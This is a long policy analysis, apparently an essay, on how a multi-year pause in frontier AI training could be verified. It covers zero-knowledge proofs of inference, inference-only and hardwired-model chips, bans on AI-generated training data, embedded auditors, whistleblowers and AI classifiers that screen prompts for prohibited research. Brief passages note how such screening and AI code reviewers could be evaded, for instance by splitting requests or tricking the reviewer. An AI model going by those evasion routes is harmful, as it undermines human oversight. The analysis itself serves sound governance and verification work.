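Governance researchers have tended to conclude that such proofs are impractical at frontier scale. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, dispute this for training. For inference, Cankaya argues that the cost is bearable because the operator only has to prove the answers that the verifier picks. The table below uses the example of 200,000 GPUs again. The last column is a more pessimistic calculation, in which the cost of a proof rises in proportion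 to the size of the model:

| Proofs per day | False share that a clean day rules out, with 95% confidence | Chips needed for a model with 13 billion weights | For a model 100 times larger, by Cankaya's estimate | For the same larger model if cost rises in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 2.7% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,100 | 0.28% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 11,000 | 0.028% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
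| 108,000 | 0.0028% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Cankaya assumes that a model 100 times larger needs only ten times as much work per proof, because the work zkLLM required grew slowly with size in tests on models of up to 13 billion weights. To detect a false share of 0.01% in one day, the operator would need about 30,000 proofs, which would use about 1.4% of the chips on this assumption. If the work grows in proportion to size, the proofs would use 14%, which is a lot for a commercial service. If the verifier could wait ten days for the same confidence, they would use between 0.14% and 1.4%.

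The length of the conversation may affect the computation needed for a proof more than the size of the model does. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so proving one token from scratch after 200,000 tokens of context means proving about 100 times as much text as in the zkLLM test. The operator could instead record hashes of the model's saved calculations and prove only the last step. That would take far less computation, but the saved calculations for each token are much larger than the token, so a cheating operator could hide more data in the steps that the verifier did not pick.

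Sampling therefore seems to make proofs practical for short requests, and perhaps for long ones if the verifier accepts a less complete check. Each proof takes thousands of times as long as the original calculation, but that alone is not a reason to reject proofs. Even if a proof took a million times as long, an operator that proved one token in a billion would use only 0.1% as much computing on proofs as on inference.

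Rounding is a problem here too, because most zero-knowledge systems work with whole numbers, whereas AI chips use rounded decimals. Converting the calculation to whole numbers barely affects the model's quality (perplexity rose from 6.520 to 6.528 for the 13-billion-weight model). But the converted model may pick a different token from the one the customer received, so the verifier would again have to accept approximate matches. Cankaya's imitation of chip rounding might solve this, but nobody has yet made it work inside a proof.

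Newer systems are designed to fix some of these problems. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is meant to prove the exact calculation the chips performed, including rounding, and to hide the model's design as well as its weights. Anyone could check the proof on an ordinary computer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but its security depends on statistical differences between honest and dishonest calculations. Before relying on it, rival states would want to know whether a well-funded attacker could make a dishonest calculation look honest.

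*FlashProve-Next* is designed for customers who want to check that they are getting the model they paid for. Its proof shows that the provider has a correct record of the calculation, but not which chips performed it. A verifier would therefore still need network taps to find out what left each rack, and some form of proof of work or memory to find out what the rack did with the rest of its time.

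### What happens to the answers afterwards

These methods all check where an answer came from, but they can't show what someone will do with it later. Suppose a developer asks its approved model to solve ten million problems, as in the earlier example, and saves the resulting 800 billion tokens. The taps record all the traffic, the recomputed answers match exactly, and the accounts show that the racks did nothing else. The developer could still use those tokens to train a new model at a hidden site or after the pause.

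Even a verifier that read the sampled prompts could not detect a developer that kept its customers' ordinary conversations. The developer might not decide to train on them until years later, so there would be nothing to find during the inspection.

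## Could chips be built that run approved models but cannot train new ones?

Caps on data links, memory wipes and recomputation all apply to chips that could train a model if the checks failed. Governments could instead replace those chips with ones that are of no practical use for training. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a ten-year pause based on this idea. Nautilus interviewed two of them, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who call the plan a hardwired pause.

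### How a hardwired pause would work

Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models, including the kind Nvidia sells today, and make inference-only chips instead. As these became available, governments would phase out the older chips so that nobody could use them to resume frontier training.

The main advantage of such chips is that companies could keep adding them to serve customers without giving a secret project much more to train on. This would ease the problem that *Agreements Have a Clock* describes.

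The overhang at the end of the pause would also be smaller, but the factories would still exist. The world has about 20 million H100 equivalents, and recent growth of 2.6-fold a year implies that factories make about a million a month. If they went back to making training chips, one month's output could repeat Astra's training in two to five weeks. Advanced chips take months to make, so other countries would have at least that much warning if a government openly resumed training.

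Holliday told Nautilus that the new chips would restrict some of the operations needed for training, and that manufacturers could also set them up to run only approved models. A chip that can't train but accepts any weights could still run a model that someone had trained in secret elsewhere.

### Blocking the operations that training needs

In each layer of a model, the chip multiplies a table of numbers that represents the text, *X*, by a table of weights, *W*. Training needs two more multiplications. If *G* is the error in the layer's output, the three are:

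- *XW*, which gives the layer's output
- *GW*ᵀ, which passes the error back to the previous layer
- *X*ᵀ*G*, which shows how to change each weight

(The ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places.) The last two make up the backward pass, and each takes about as much arithmetic as the first.

A chip that can do the first multiplication with any weights can also do the second, because it is the same kind of calculation with the weights rearranged. The third is different because it multiplies two sets of temporary results, but inference needs this operation too. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), which studies hardware with fixed weights, points out that attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, multiplies temporary results by each other. A chip that could not do this could not run today's language models.

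The designer would have to rely on less direct restrictions. Training changes weights by tiny amounts. A chip that stores each weight in four bits, with only 16 possible values, would round most of those changes away. A small memory would leave no room for the intermediate results of training. The designer could also omit any path for writing new values into the memory that holds the weights.

These restrictions would slow training but might not prevent it, since other computers could do the steps that the chips could not. If 20 million inference-only chips were each ten times less efficient at training than an H100, together they could repeat Astra's run in one to three weeks. If they were 1,000 times less efficient, the run would take two to five years. To guarantee a year's warning, the chips would have to be roughly 200 to 500 times less efficient than an H100, and even less efficient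 if there were more of them.

Chips designed for inference have existed for a decade, but their designers had no reason to make training impractical. Google announced its first TPU, an inference chip, in May 2016 and revealed its first training machine, built from TPU v2 chips, a year later, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). The first TPU did 30 times as much inference per watt as the GPUs of its day. That suggests specialisation can be worthwhile, but it doesn't show how well the chip would withstand a determined attempt to use it for training.

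US export controls show the risk of relying on a chip's performance figures. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that the rules focused on China's ability to train models and overlooked inference, which left Chinese companies with access to Nvidia's H20. The H20 is a general AI chip with reduced performance and can still train models. A pause enforced through chip design would need a much stricter definition of "inference-only", or manufacturers would probably sell chips that barely met it.

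The way companies now build inference systems makes the definition harder. Inference has two steps: prefill, in which the chip reads the whole prompt at once, and decoding, in which it generates the answer one token at a time. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic, like training, while decoding mostly needs fast memory. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes several partnerships that use different chips for the two steps. In one, AMD supplies a rack of 72 chips with 31 TB of memory for prefill, and Cerebras supplies very large chips for decoding.

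The AMD rack has about two to four times the memory needed to train a model with a trillion weights, even though this system uses it for inference. Amazon's Trainium chip was designed for training and turned out to be very good at prefill, according to Techzine's *Cerebras partnership breathes new life into AWS Trainium*. Regulators could therefore restrict chips for decoding fairly easily, but a good prefill chip would be hard to distinguish from a training chip by performance.

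### Building one model into the chip

A model-specific chip avoids much of this difficulty because the factory would build the design and weights of an approved model into the silicon. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday give such a chip as an example of an inference-only chip in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, the Spanish version of their article in Mint.

Taalas, a startup in Toronto, already makes such a chip. Its HC1 contains Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, as AI Central's *Hardwired* explains. A single transistor in the HC1 stores four bits and does the associated multiplication, so the chip doesn't have to fetch weights from memory.

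Taalas says the HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200, and uses about 200 watts. It puts the cost at 0.75 cents per million tokens, compared with about two cents for similar public models on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Nobody had published independent tests of the HC1 when AI Central reported these figures.

This is probably the strongest of the designs for a pause. The owner can't load a different model or change the built-in weights, so inspectors would not have to recompute answers to find out which main model produced them. They would still have to check that each chip contained the approved model, for example by supervising the factory and testing a sample of finished chips.

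However, no evidence yet shows that the method works for a frontier model. At 8 billion weights per chip, one copy of a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 HC1-sized chips, which together would use about 25 kilowatts. Newer manufacturing processes should reduce the number of chips. The chips would have to pass results to each other for every token, which AI Central considers a far harder engineering problem than running a small model on one chip.

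The HC1 also stores most weights in only three bits, which makes the model's answers somewhat worse. Taalas plans to use a standard four-bit format in its second generation, expected in late 2026 or early 2027. With either format, the temporary results stored for each conversation still need ordinary memory, which limits how many long conversations the chip can handle.

Model-specific chips also create a security problem. Anyone who obtains one has a physical copy of the weights, and a well-equipped laboratory could probably read them by taking the chip apart. A cheat could then load the weights onto older chips and continue training the model, without pretraining one first. Developers would probably want to keep these chips in guarded data centres, at least the ones that hold their best models.

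The main commercial disadvantage of a model-specific chip is that it becomes outdated when a better model appears. A pause would largely remove this disadvantage, because companies could use the same model for years. Eichengreen and colleagues expect a pause to make such chips more attractive. Buyers would still need to be confident that the pause would last long enough for the chips to earn back their cost.

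### Locks and licences

A more flexible chip could run any model a regulator had approved. The regulator would calculate a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and sign it with a secret key. Before running the model, the chip would calculate the fingerprint again and check the signature with a matching public key built in at the factory. If the signature was valid, the chip would lock its weight memory and run the model. The chip could also require a licence that expired after a few months, so that regulators could withdraw a model they had approved by mistake.

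Signed weights would stop the owner from loading an unapproved model, but the chip would also have to restrict which programs it ran. Otherwise, the owner could load an approved model and train it further. The offline licences described earlier only count operations, so they would not prevent training or the use of unapproved models.

Other kinds of secure hardware report on a chip's work without blocking it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could prove how much computation they had used for a job without revealing the model or data. It also discusses attacks on each mechanism. These attacks are a greater concern when a rival state owns the chips than when a company does, because a government with millions of chips can spend years trying to open a few, and a weakness in one may allow it to unlock them all.

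| Design | Does it prevent training? | Does it prevent unapproved models? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted operations | It slows training by an amount that depends on the design | No |
| One model built into the chip | Yes, for the built-in weights | Yes, apart from any adjustable parts |
| Signed weights and programs | Yes, while the lock works | Yes, while the lock works |
| A licence that counts operations | No | No |

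For an international pause, combining designs would make sense. A chip that accepted only signed weights and was also 500 times less efficient at training would still slow down a cheat who broke the signature check. A model-specific chip could have an expiring licence, since regulators may need to switch off a model that nobody can delete. The United States and China could each sign the approved weights, but short licences would let either government shut down the other's services by refusing to renew them.

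### Replacing the old chips

The Mint article gives no timetable for the transition. Ordinary chips take several years to develop, and *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the hardware needed for AI-generated video, notes that new manufacturing plants also take years to build. Taalas claims it can ship cards about two months after receiving a model's weights, because it changes only two of the chip's roughly 100 metal layers. But that estimate applies to small models on a chip whose basic design already exists.

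Suppose engineers need two years to design and test an inference-only chip for frontier models. If factories then made replacements at today's rate of about 12 million H100 equivalents a year, replacing all 20 million existing ones would take another 20 months. Most of the old chips would remain in use for the first two or three years of a ten-year pause. The transition would be faster if governments replaced only the chips needed to serve customers and retired those that companies had used for research.

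Customers would probably have enough capacity in the meantime, because a pause would free many research chips. But the older chips would need the limits on data links and memory described earlier, or some other reliable way to check them. Article VII of MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to switch off chips that had neither, and inspectors or approved equipment would make sure they stayed off.

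Governments would also have to decide what "phased out" means. If they put the old chips in storage, a country that left the agreement could use them straight away. Destroying the chips would remove this risk, but it would be expensive while many could still serve customers. A reasonable compromise might be to let owners use them until replacements arrived, then destroy them at a site where inspectors from both sides could check each serial number.

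Some training-capable chips would have to remain for legitimate research. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest "scientific preserves", where researchers could use them for openly declared work under international supervision. The preserves would need a strict limit on their total compute, since a few large ones could otherwise contain enough chips for another frontier training run.

### Correcting an approved model

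Building weights into silicon makes security fixes much harder. In the earlier example of a coding assistant that revealed passwords, the developer could fine-tune the model to remove the flaw. But according to ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*, a Finnish article about Taalas, nobody can correct or fine-tune a model built into a chip without making a new chip.

This is true of the built-in weights, but the HC1 also has a small amount of ordinary memory for adapters. An adapter is a set of extra numbers that changes the model's behaviour while leaving the original weights alone. The best-known kind replaces the output *XW* with

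*X*(*W* + *AB*),

where *A* and *B* are two thin tables of adjustable numbers. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With 16 columns in *A* and 16 rows in *B*, the adapter needs only about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

That may well be enough to correct the assistant's behaviour. The developer would train the adapter on training-capable chips, perhaps in one of the scientific preserves. The regulator could then test and sign it, and the model-specific chips would accept only signed adapters.

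But adapters also weaken the guarantee that makes model-specific chips attractive. If owners could load any adapter, they could give an approved model new skills or remove its safety training. Less adapter memory would reduce this danger but also limit which flaws developers could fix.

If an adapter could not fix a serious flaw, the developer would need new chips. Taalas claims it can ship the first cards in two months. Even if that held for frontier models, replacing every card would take longer. Regulators would then have to choose between leaving a dangerous model in service and making an expensive fleet of chips worthless. The chips' owners would probably strongly resist the second option.

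For this reason, building only model-specific chips would be risky. They suit models that people have used for a year or more without finding serious problems. Newer models could run on chips with signed weights, and some of those chips could remain in reserve in case a built-in model failed.

### Learning from forward passes alone

An inference-only chip can do a forward pass, the calculation that turns a prompt into an answer. Standard training also needs a backward pass, but some kinds of learning do not.

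The simplest way to improve a model without training it is to add information to its prompt. A model can often learn a new task from a few examples, and an agent can save notes about what worked and read them later. No inference-only chip would prevent this, because the weights stay the same. But the model has to reread the notes each time, and it can use only as many as fit in its prompt.

*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that extra inference can also sometimes bring a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP up to frontier-level results. Cheap inference-only chips would make this extra inference more affordable. A hardwired pause would therefore limit training much more effectively than it would limit what approved models could do.

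It is also possible to adjust numbers using forward passes alone. The method makes a small random change, *z*, first in one direction and then in the other, and compares the errors, *L*. The difference gives the slope in that direction:

slope ≈ [*L*(*w* + ε*z*) − *L*(*w* − ε*z*)] / 2ε,

where *w* stands for the adjustable numbers and ε for the size of the change. The software then moves *w* a little in whichever direction reduced the error.

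Researchers have fine-tuned language models this way, but each test gives the slope in only one direction. Ordinary training finds the slope for every weight, using about as much compute as three forward passes. Pretraining a frontier model with 100 billion weights one direction at a time would be far too slow by any method now in wide use. Fine-tuning is easier because a small set of changes may be enough.

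On a model-specific chip, this method could change only the adapters, since the main weights are fixed. If every adapter needed a signature, the owner could not try thousands of random variations. Chips with restricted operations but no lock on their weights would be more vulnerable. Before approving such a chip, engineers should test how quickly it can train with forward passes alone, as well as with the standard method.

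### When fewer old chips are enough

Chips that only run approved models cannot stop people from finding more efficient ways to train models on existing chips. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that a pause could last a decade or more only if training efficiency does not improve too quickly.

Repeating Astra's run in one year would take about 42,000 H100s today, if OpenAI used H100s. The number needed later depends on how fast the computation required for a given level of ability falls:

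| Yearly reduction in the computation needed | H100s after five years | H100s after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.2 | 17,000 | 6,700 |
| By a factor of 1.5 | 5,500 | 720 |
| By a factor of 3 | 170 | Less than 1 |

The last row uses the estimate cited by MIRI. Progress could continue at that rate for ten years only if models became much smaller, because a frontier model would not fit on a single H100. The middle row uses Rahman's assumption that progress would be slower under a treaty. Even at that slower rate, a hidden stock of 20,000 chips that would need 25 months for the training run today could repeat it in about two weeks after ten years.

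Failures of old chips during that time would not help much. If 5% failed each year, about 60% would still work after ten years, and the same run would take around three weeks. Phasing out the declared chips would therefore become more important as the pause went on, and inspectors would need to find smaller and smaller hidden stocks.

A hardwired pause might slow these improvements, because researchers need chips that can train models to test new methods at scale. The scientific preserves could speed them up if they allowed research on efficient training and published the results, so excluding that subject would be safer.

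### Controlling the factories

The proposal depends on a supply chain in which a few companies make parts that nobody else can easily replace. ASML relies on the German company Zeiss for mirrors, and chipmakers get high-purity quartz from only a few places. Mint also recommends controls on refined rare earths, which come from a small number of countries. *AI breakout time* points out that lithography machines costing $400 million each are much easier to track than chips costing $40,000.

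Inspectors could concentrate on memory and packaging instead of monitoring every chip factory equally. *Measured from the feed* cites an estimate that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. The rest of the advanced logic capacity makes other products, such as phone processors.

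Taalas's design needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. If similar chips worked for frontier models, governments could tightly restrict both technologies without stopping the production of inference hardware. These restrictions would make covert training harder but not impossible, because Cerebras makes chips that can train models using on-chip memory.

Consumer chips could eventually become a problem too. According to Astral Codex Ten, if consumer hardware production seems likely to grow to about twice its present level, Plan A would have governments cap sales of ordinary chips, require new designs that could not train AI, or both.

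Supply controls work best if both the United States and China want the pause. Fithian says China can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs other components from abroad. He thinks the controls could considerably slow a country that refused to take part, but that forcing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one.

Controlling new production also doesn't affect chips that already exist. China could repeat Astra's run in about one to two weeks if it used all of its roughly 2.8 million H100 equivalents. The researchers assume that the United States and China both want to pause, but that each will do so only if it can verify the other's compliance. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a time and that this might interest China in joining. He thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of the plan, but that a severe AI-enabled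 cyberattack could change it quickly.

### Data from chips that cannot train

Inference-only chips would still produce text, code and solutions that someone could use to train another model, and they might make that data cheaper to produce. At the cost Taalas claims, generating the 800 billion tokens in the earlier example would cost about $6,000 instead of $800,000. However, the HC1's 8-billion-weight model is much smaller than the one in that example and would solve fewer difficult problems.

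Older chips could then train on the best answers. The inference-only chips would not need any changes, so inspectors who checked their hardware would find nothing wrong.

Model-specific chips would, however, make reinforcement learning harder. A hidden site could not load each new version of its model onto them, so all the rollouts would have to come from the original approved model, unless the cheater could load adapters without permission. Those rollouts might still be good enough to train on, as they nearly were in Tian and colleagues' single-round experiment with a small maths model.

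## What about the data and research that approved models may lawfully produce?

Suppose a data centre passes every technical check and runs two ordinary inference jobs. One produces a training set of 800 billion tokens of solved programming problems for a paying customer. In the other, another customer asks the model to design a more efficient way to train language models, which might let someone build a forbidden model with fewer chips.

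The training set is easier to regulate than a new training method. It takes up about 1.6 TB and does little harm until someone trains on it, so a rule can apply at that point. A new method might take up a few pages, and anyone who has read them can use it years later without keeping a copy.

### Two bans on training data

The AI Futures Project suggests two promises for companies that must sell a minimum share of their computing to outside customers. The first is not to buy AI-generated data from anyone else, which addresses contractors who generate rollouts, grade them and sell them back. The second is not to train on customer data or any other records left over from serving customers. Those records include the developer's own logs, which contain problems, attempts and often signs of whether the attempts worked.

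During a full pause, a developer that obeys the rules has no frontier training to use such data in. The bans would therefore matter mostly once the pause ended, and they would have to cover everything generated during the pause for as long as it remained useful.

A ban on buying such data would also miss gifts, swaps and datasets that a contractor posts online for free, so it would be safer to ban training on the data, however the developer obtained it. But much new text and code is partly AI-written, so a literal ban could stop a developer from using a newspaper's archive. A more practical rule would ban training on data generated for that purpose and limit the AI-written share of all other training data. Scher suggests limiting which models may generate training data and which subjects it may cover.

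A complete ban on using logs would make repairs harder. To fix a coding assistant that reveals passwords, the developer needs examples of the attack, and the best ones are probably in customers' conversations. A regulator could allow a small, listed set of examples for each repair. The repair described earlier used 100 million tokens, a tiny fraction of a useful stockpile. Inspectors would still have to check the set's contents, since Sheng and colleagues found that a few thousand well-chosen attempts can teach a model a narrow skill.

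### Auditors inside the companies

The AI Futures Project wants auditors, with the same access as privileged employees, to check that inference sales are genuine and that forbidden data does not enter training. An auditor could list the files a training job had read, then ask for the contract or other record showing where each one came from.

Outside assessors are starting to get some of this access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the assessment, they can see partly trained models, source code and training data. Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months. However, the assessors are there to study alignment and safeguards, not to trace data.

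The companies and assessors have argued mostly about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI tried in early October to get significant control over what outsiders could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval rights over full reports. Under the November agreements, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

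Enforcing a data ban depends more on whether a regulator can see the findings before anyone removes anything from them. Delay would also be a problem, because an auditor who had to wait months might discover a forbidden dataset only after the company had trained on it. *total research transparency would be nice*, a first-hand account of METR's work on a risk report, describes how lawyers and communications staff vetted the companies' answers, and how for months only a small group at METR could discuss the material.

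According to Reuters, the companies may bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it could make a data ban harder to enforce, because somebody has to compare the buyer's records with the seller's to detect an illegal data sale. The regulator could make that comparison itself.

It should probably choose and pay the auditors too. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

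### Whistleblowers

The AI Futures Project would also rely on staff interviews and whistleblower protection. How well these work depends on how many people know about a violation. If *n* people know and each has a chance *q* of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the same formula as for sampled records. If *q* is 2%, five people give a 10% chance of a report, 50 people give 64% and 200 give 98%. Buying a huge dataset involves engineers, accountants and the supplier's staff, so it would be hard to keep secret for long, but copying the company's own logs might take only a handful of people.

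The formula assumes that people decide independently whether to report, but one dismissal can frighten a whole company out of reporting. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, but even a mistaken belief that talking to evaluators can get people fired would make reports less likely.

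Legal protection for whistleblowers could raise *q*. MIRI's draft treaty would void any confidentiality agreement that stopped someone from reporting a violation, forbid retaliation, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the US Congress pass whistleblower protections now. They also describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, which would make developers report on risks from internal use of their models and disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The duties they list do not include reporting where training data came from.

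### Records of data and customers

A regulator could require a record for every dataset of who made it, when, and with which model, if any. The developer would register a digital fingerprint of each dataset so that it could not later replace the contents without detection. Auditors would trace a random sample of files back to their sources. The developer would then need false paperwork, and probably an accomplice at the supplier, to pass off purchased rollouts as human work.

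Checking the trained model directly would be better. Scher cites research on how a developer could prove which data it had used to train a model, but says the methods need more work. If they become reliable, inspectors could check the verified data with software that detects AI-written text.

Recomputation makes the ban on logs harder to enforce because it requires an archive of prompts and answers, which would be an excellent training set. The operator and the verifier could each hold half of the archive's decryption key and decrypt only the sampled records. The operator could still copy the traffic before encrypting it, so auditors would also have to watch for copies.

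Sellers of inference could also identify their larger customers, such as those buying more than 10 billion tokens a month. That many tokens would cost about $10,000 at the earlier price of $1 per million. A buyer who wanted 800 billion tokens within a month without giving a name would then need at least 80 accounts, and shared owners, addresses or payment details might link those accounts.

Limits on affiliated customers would deal with the most suspicious sales. Sales to a company that the developer owns or finances would not count towards the developer's required share of outside customers. The rule should also cover independent firms that earn most of their income from AI developers, since a data contractor can work for a developer without belonging to it. These firms would have to keep the same data records as developers.

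These measures would work much better within one country than between rival states:

| Measure | Within one country | Between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors inside companies | Strong, if the regulator chooses them and sees everything they find | Useful at known companies if each state can send its own auditors |
| Whistleblowers | Strong against schemes that involve many people | Weaker, because a government can choose loyal staff and threaten their families |
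| Records of data origin | Useful, since false records can lead to prosecution | Weak, because a government can falsify them |
| Customer identification | Useful for large orders | Weak, because a government can set up front companies |
| Limits on affiliated customers | Useful | Very weak, because a government can direct companies it does not own |

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list six ways to verify an agreement, including whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. They consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on the number of accomplices, their loyalty and their skill at lying.

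Data also crosses borders easily. A Chinese company could buy answers from an American model, or the reverse, and neither government would want to give the other its companies' customer lists. MIRI suggests that countries outside its treaty could lose access to models over the internet, but that would not affect rivals inside the treaty. An international agreement should probably assume that every party already has any data the approved models could have produced, and set its limits on training chips low enough to allow for that. The data bans still seem worthwhile within a single country.

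### Which research would be illegal?

Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. An international office would decide which restricted research to monitor and which to ban.

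Many projects would be hard to classify. The sceptical post *AI 2040* discusses a dispute from the Plan A scenario. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning and thinks it might be able to build a system that learns on the job from small amounts of data. This would be very useful to ordinary customers, but it might also be a major advance in AI. The post objects that the plan has no procedure for the two governments to settle such disagreements.

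Limits on chips would not stop this research. Scher cites an estimate that developers could have found about half of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100 equivalents, less than half of MIRI's threshold for registering a cluster. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to find out which of its methods were worth using.

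### Twenty-eight ways to check

In June 2026, Scher listed 28 mechanisms for verifying restrictions on AI research, including a few that help to prevent violations but do not detect them:

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence work, search warrants, sting operations |
| Known AI organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, registered research plans |
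| Declared chips | 5 | Screening prompts and answers, reviewing training code and data, allowing only approved models |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Protecting weights, algorithms and data from theft |

Scher thinks governments could easily introduce whistleblower programmes, interviews, traditional intelligence work and signed statements. In the statements, five or more employees from different divisions would regularly declare that their organisation was not doing or planning restricted research. The statements would be cheap but would not stop a competent cheat. US regulators have stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, which is a precedent for resident auditors.

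The measures that are ready now mostly depend on people, but approved models may reduce the number of people a secret project needs. Scher warns that once AI can do this research itself, a secret project will need only computing power. If three people supervised it, the whistleblower formula would give a 6% chance of a report in a year. Even an excellent whistleblower programme would therefore become less useful as approved models got better at research.

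Automated measures could fill some of this gap. Scher is most hopeful about AI systems that read the code at known organisations and report only suspected violations. Inspectors would have to know that the system had read all the code and that nobody could trick it into ignoring something. Scher also wants inspectors to review any permitted training for unfamiliar methods. A secret project might invent a method on a few hidden chips but need a large declared data centre to get the full benefit, and the review could expose the method there.

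### Screening what people ask

Since approved models may do the research, inspectors might want to check what people ask the models to do. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, could scan every prompt, answer and tool call and flag anything that looked like prohibited research. Many AI companies already use classifiers to look for misuse such as attempts to make biological weapons, so Scher expects it would be fairly easy to add AI research to what they look for.

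Proving to an outsider that the classifier had read everything would be much harder. Inspectors could use the sampling system described earlier. For each sampled record, the sealed machine would rerun the classifier and check that the operator had recorded the same result. With 3,000 checks a day, an operator who skipped one carefully chosen request in a million would have a 0.3% chance of being caught on any given day, and about a 67% chance over a year.

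Users could also disguise their requests or split the work into questions that each look harmless. A few chips are enough to run a model, including one with published weights, so screening gives high confidence only if it covers nearly all the chips that could run a capable model.

Customers would lose considerable privacy. Companies already read some of their customers' traffic automatically, but a pause would make this compulsory and let an outside authority check it. Lawyers, doctors and journalists could not opt out. A government could also change the classifier to search for political opponents instead of AI researchers, and Scher lists political repression among the risks of these measures.

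It would help to run the classifier inside the data centre, have it report only its alarms, and have an AI reviewer check those alarms before any person saw them. The AI Futures Project points out that operators can erase an AI auditor's memory afterwards, unlike a human's. Rival states would both have to approve the classifier and every change to it, so that the verifier could not use the alarms to search for secrets.

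### Why most alarms would be false

When violations are very rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. If a share *b* of requests is prohibited, the classifier catches a share *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the innocent ones, then the share of alarms that are correct is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The 200,000 GPUs in Cankaya's example answer about 17 billion requests a day. As an illustration, assume that one request in a million is prohibited research, which is 17,000 a day, and that the classifier catches 90% of them:

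| Innocent requests wrongly flagged | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 170 million | 0.009% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17 million | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 170,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 17,000 | 47% |

A classifier that wrongly flags only one innocent request in 1,000 would produce more than 1,100 alarms for every correct one. At one minute per alarm, reviewing one day's alarms would take about 35,000 people eight hours.

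Looking for patterns across a customer's requests would work better. With the same classifier, an innocent customer who sends 1,000 requests will cause about one false alarm. A research project that sends 1,000 requests, a fifth of them prohibited, will cause about 180 correct alarms. Investigators could look only at the few customers with more than 20 alarms.

Some customers would be wrongly flagged more often than others. A university course on machine learning or a hospital that builds diagnostic software could trigger alarms all day. Scher's proposal to register research plans would help, because investigators could compare the alarms with what the hospital had permission to do. The hospital's staff would have less privacy than other customers, but investigators would not have to treat them as suspects repeatedly.

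Screening seems practical for finding large, careless projects within one country, if courts or an independent body control its use. It would be much less reliable against a rival government, which could run a capable model on hidden chips.

### Getting more from the same weights

Even if nobody used an approved model for prohibited research, it could become much more useful during a pause with better tools, cheaper inference and more computation for each task. Scher and colleagues cite OpenAI's o-series, models that reason at length before answering, as an early sign that progress may come to depend less on large training runs.

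Cheaper inference can itself make a model more capable. Suppose a model fixes a certain kind of software fault in 5% of its attempts, and a test shows which attempts worked. If the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one fix. If inference becomes three times cheaper, the same money buys 60 attempts, which raises the chance to 95%. The benefit is smaller when no test exists.

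Better tools have a similar effect on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. A tool that lets it correct half of its mistakes raises this to 61%, and one that lets it correct nine out of ten raises it to 90%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a modest improvement in the surrounding software can make an unreliable agent useful.

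Epoch AI recently estimated that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, which implies that each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. Part of the gain may have come from chips better suited to inference. Taalas claims a much larger gain for its chip with built-in weights.

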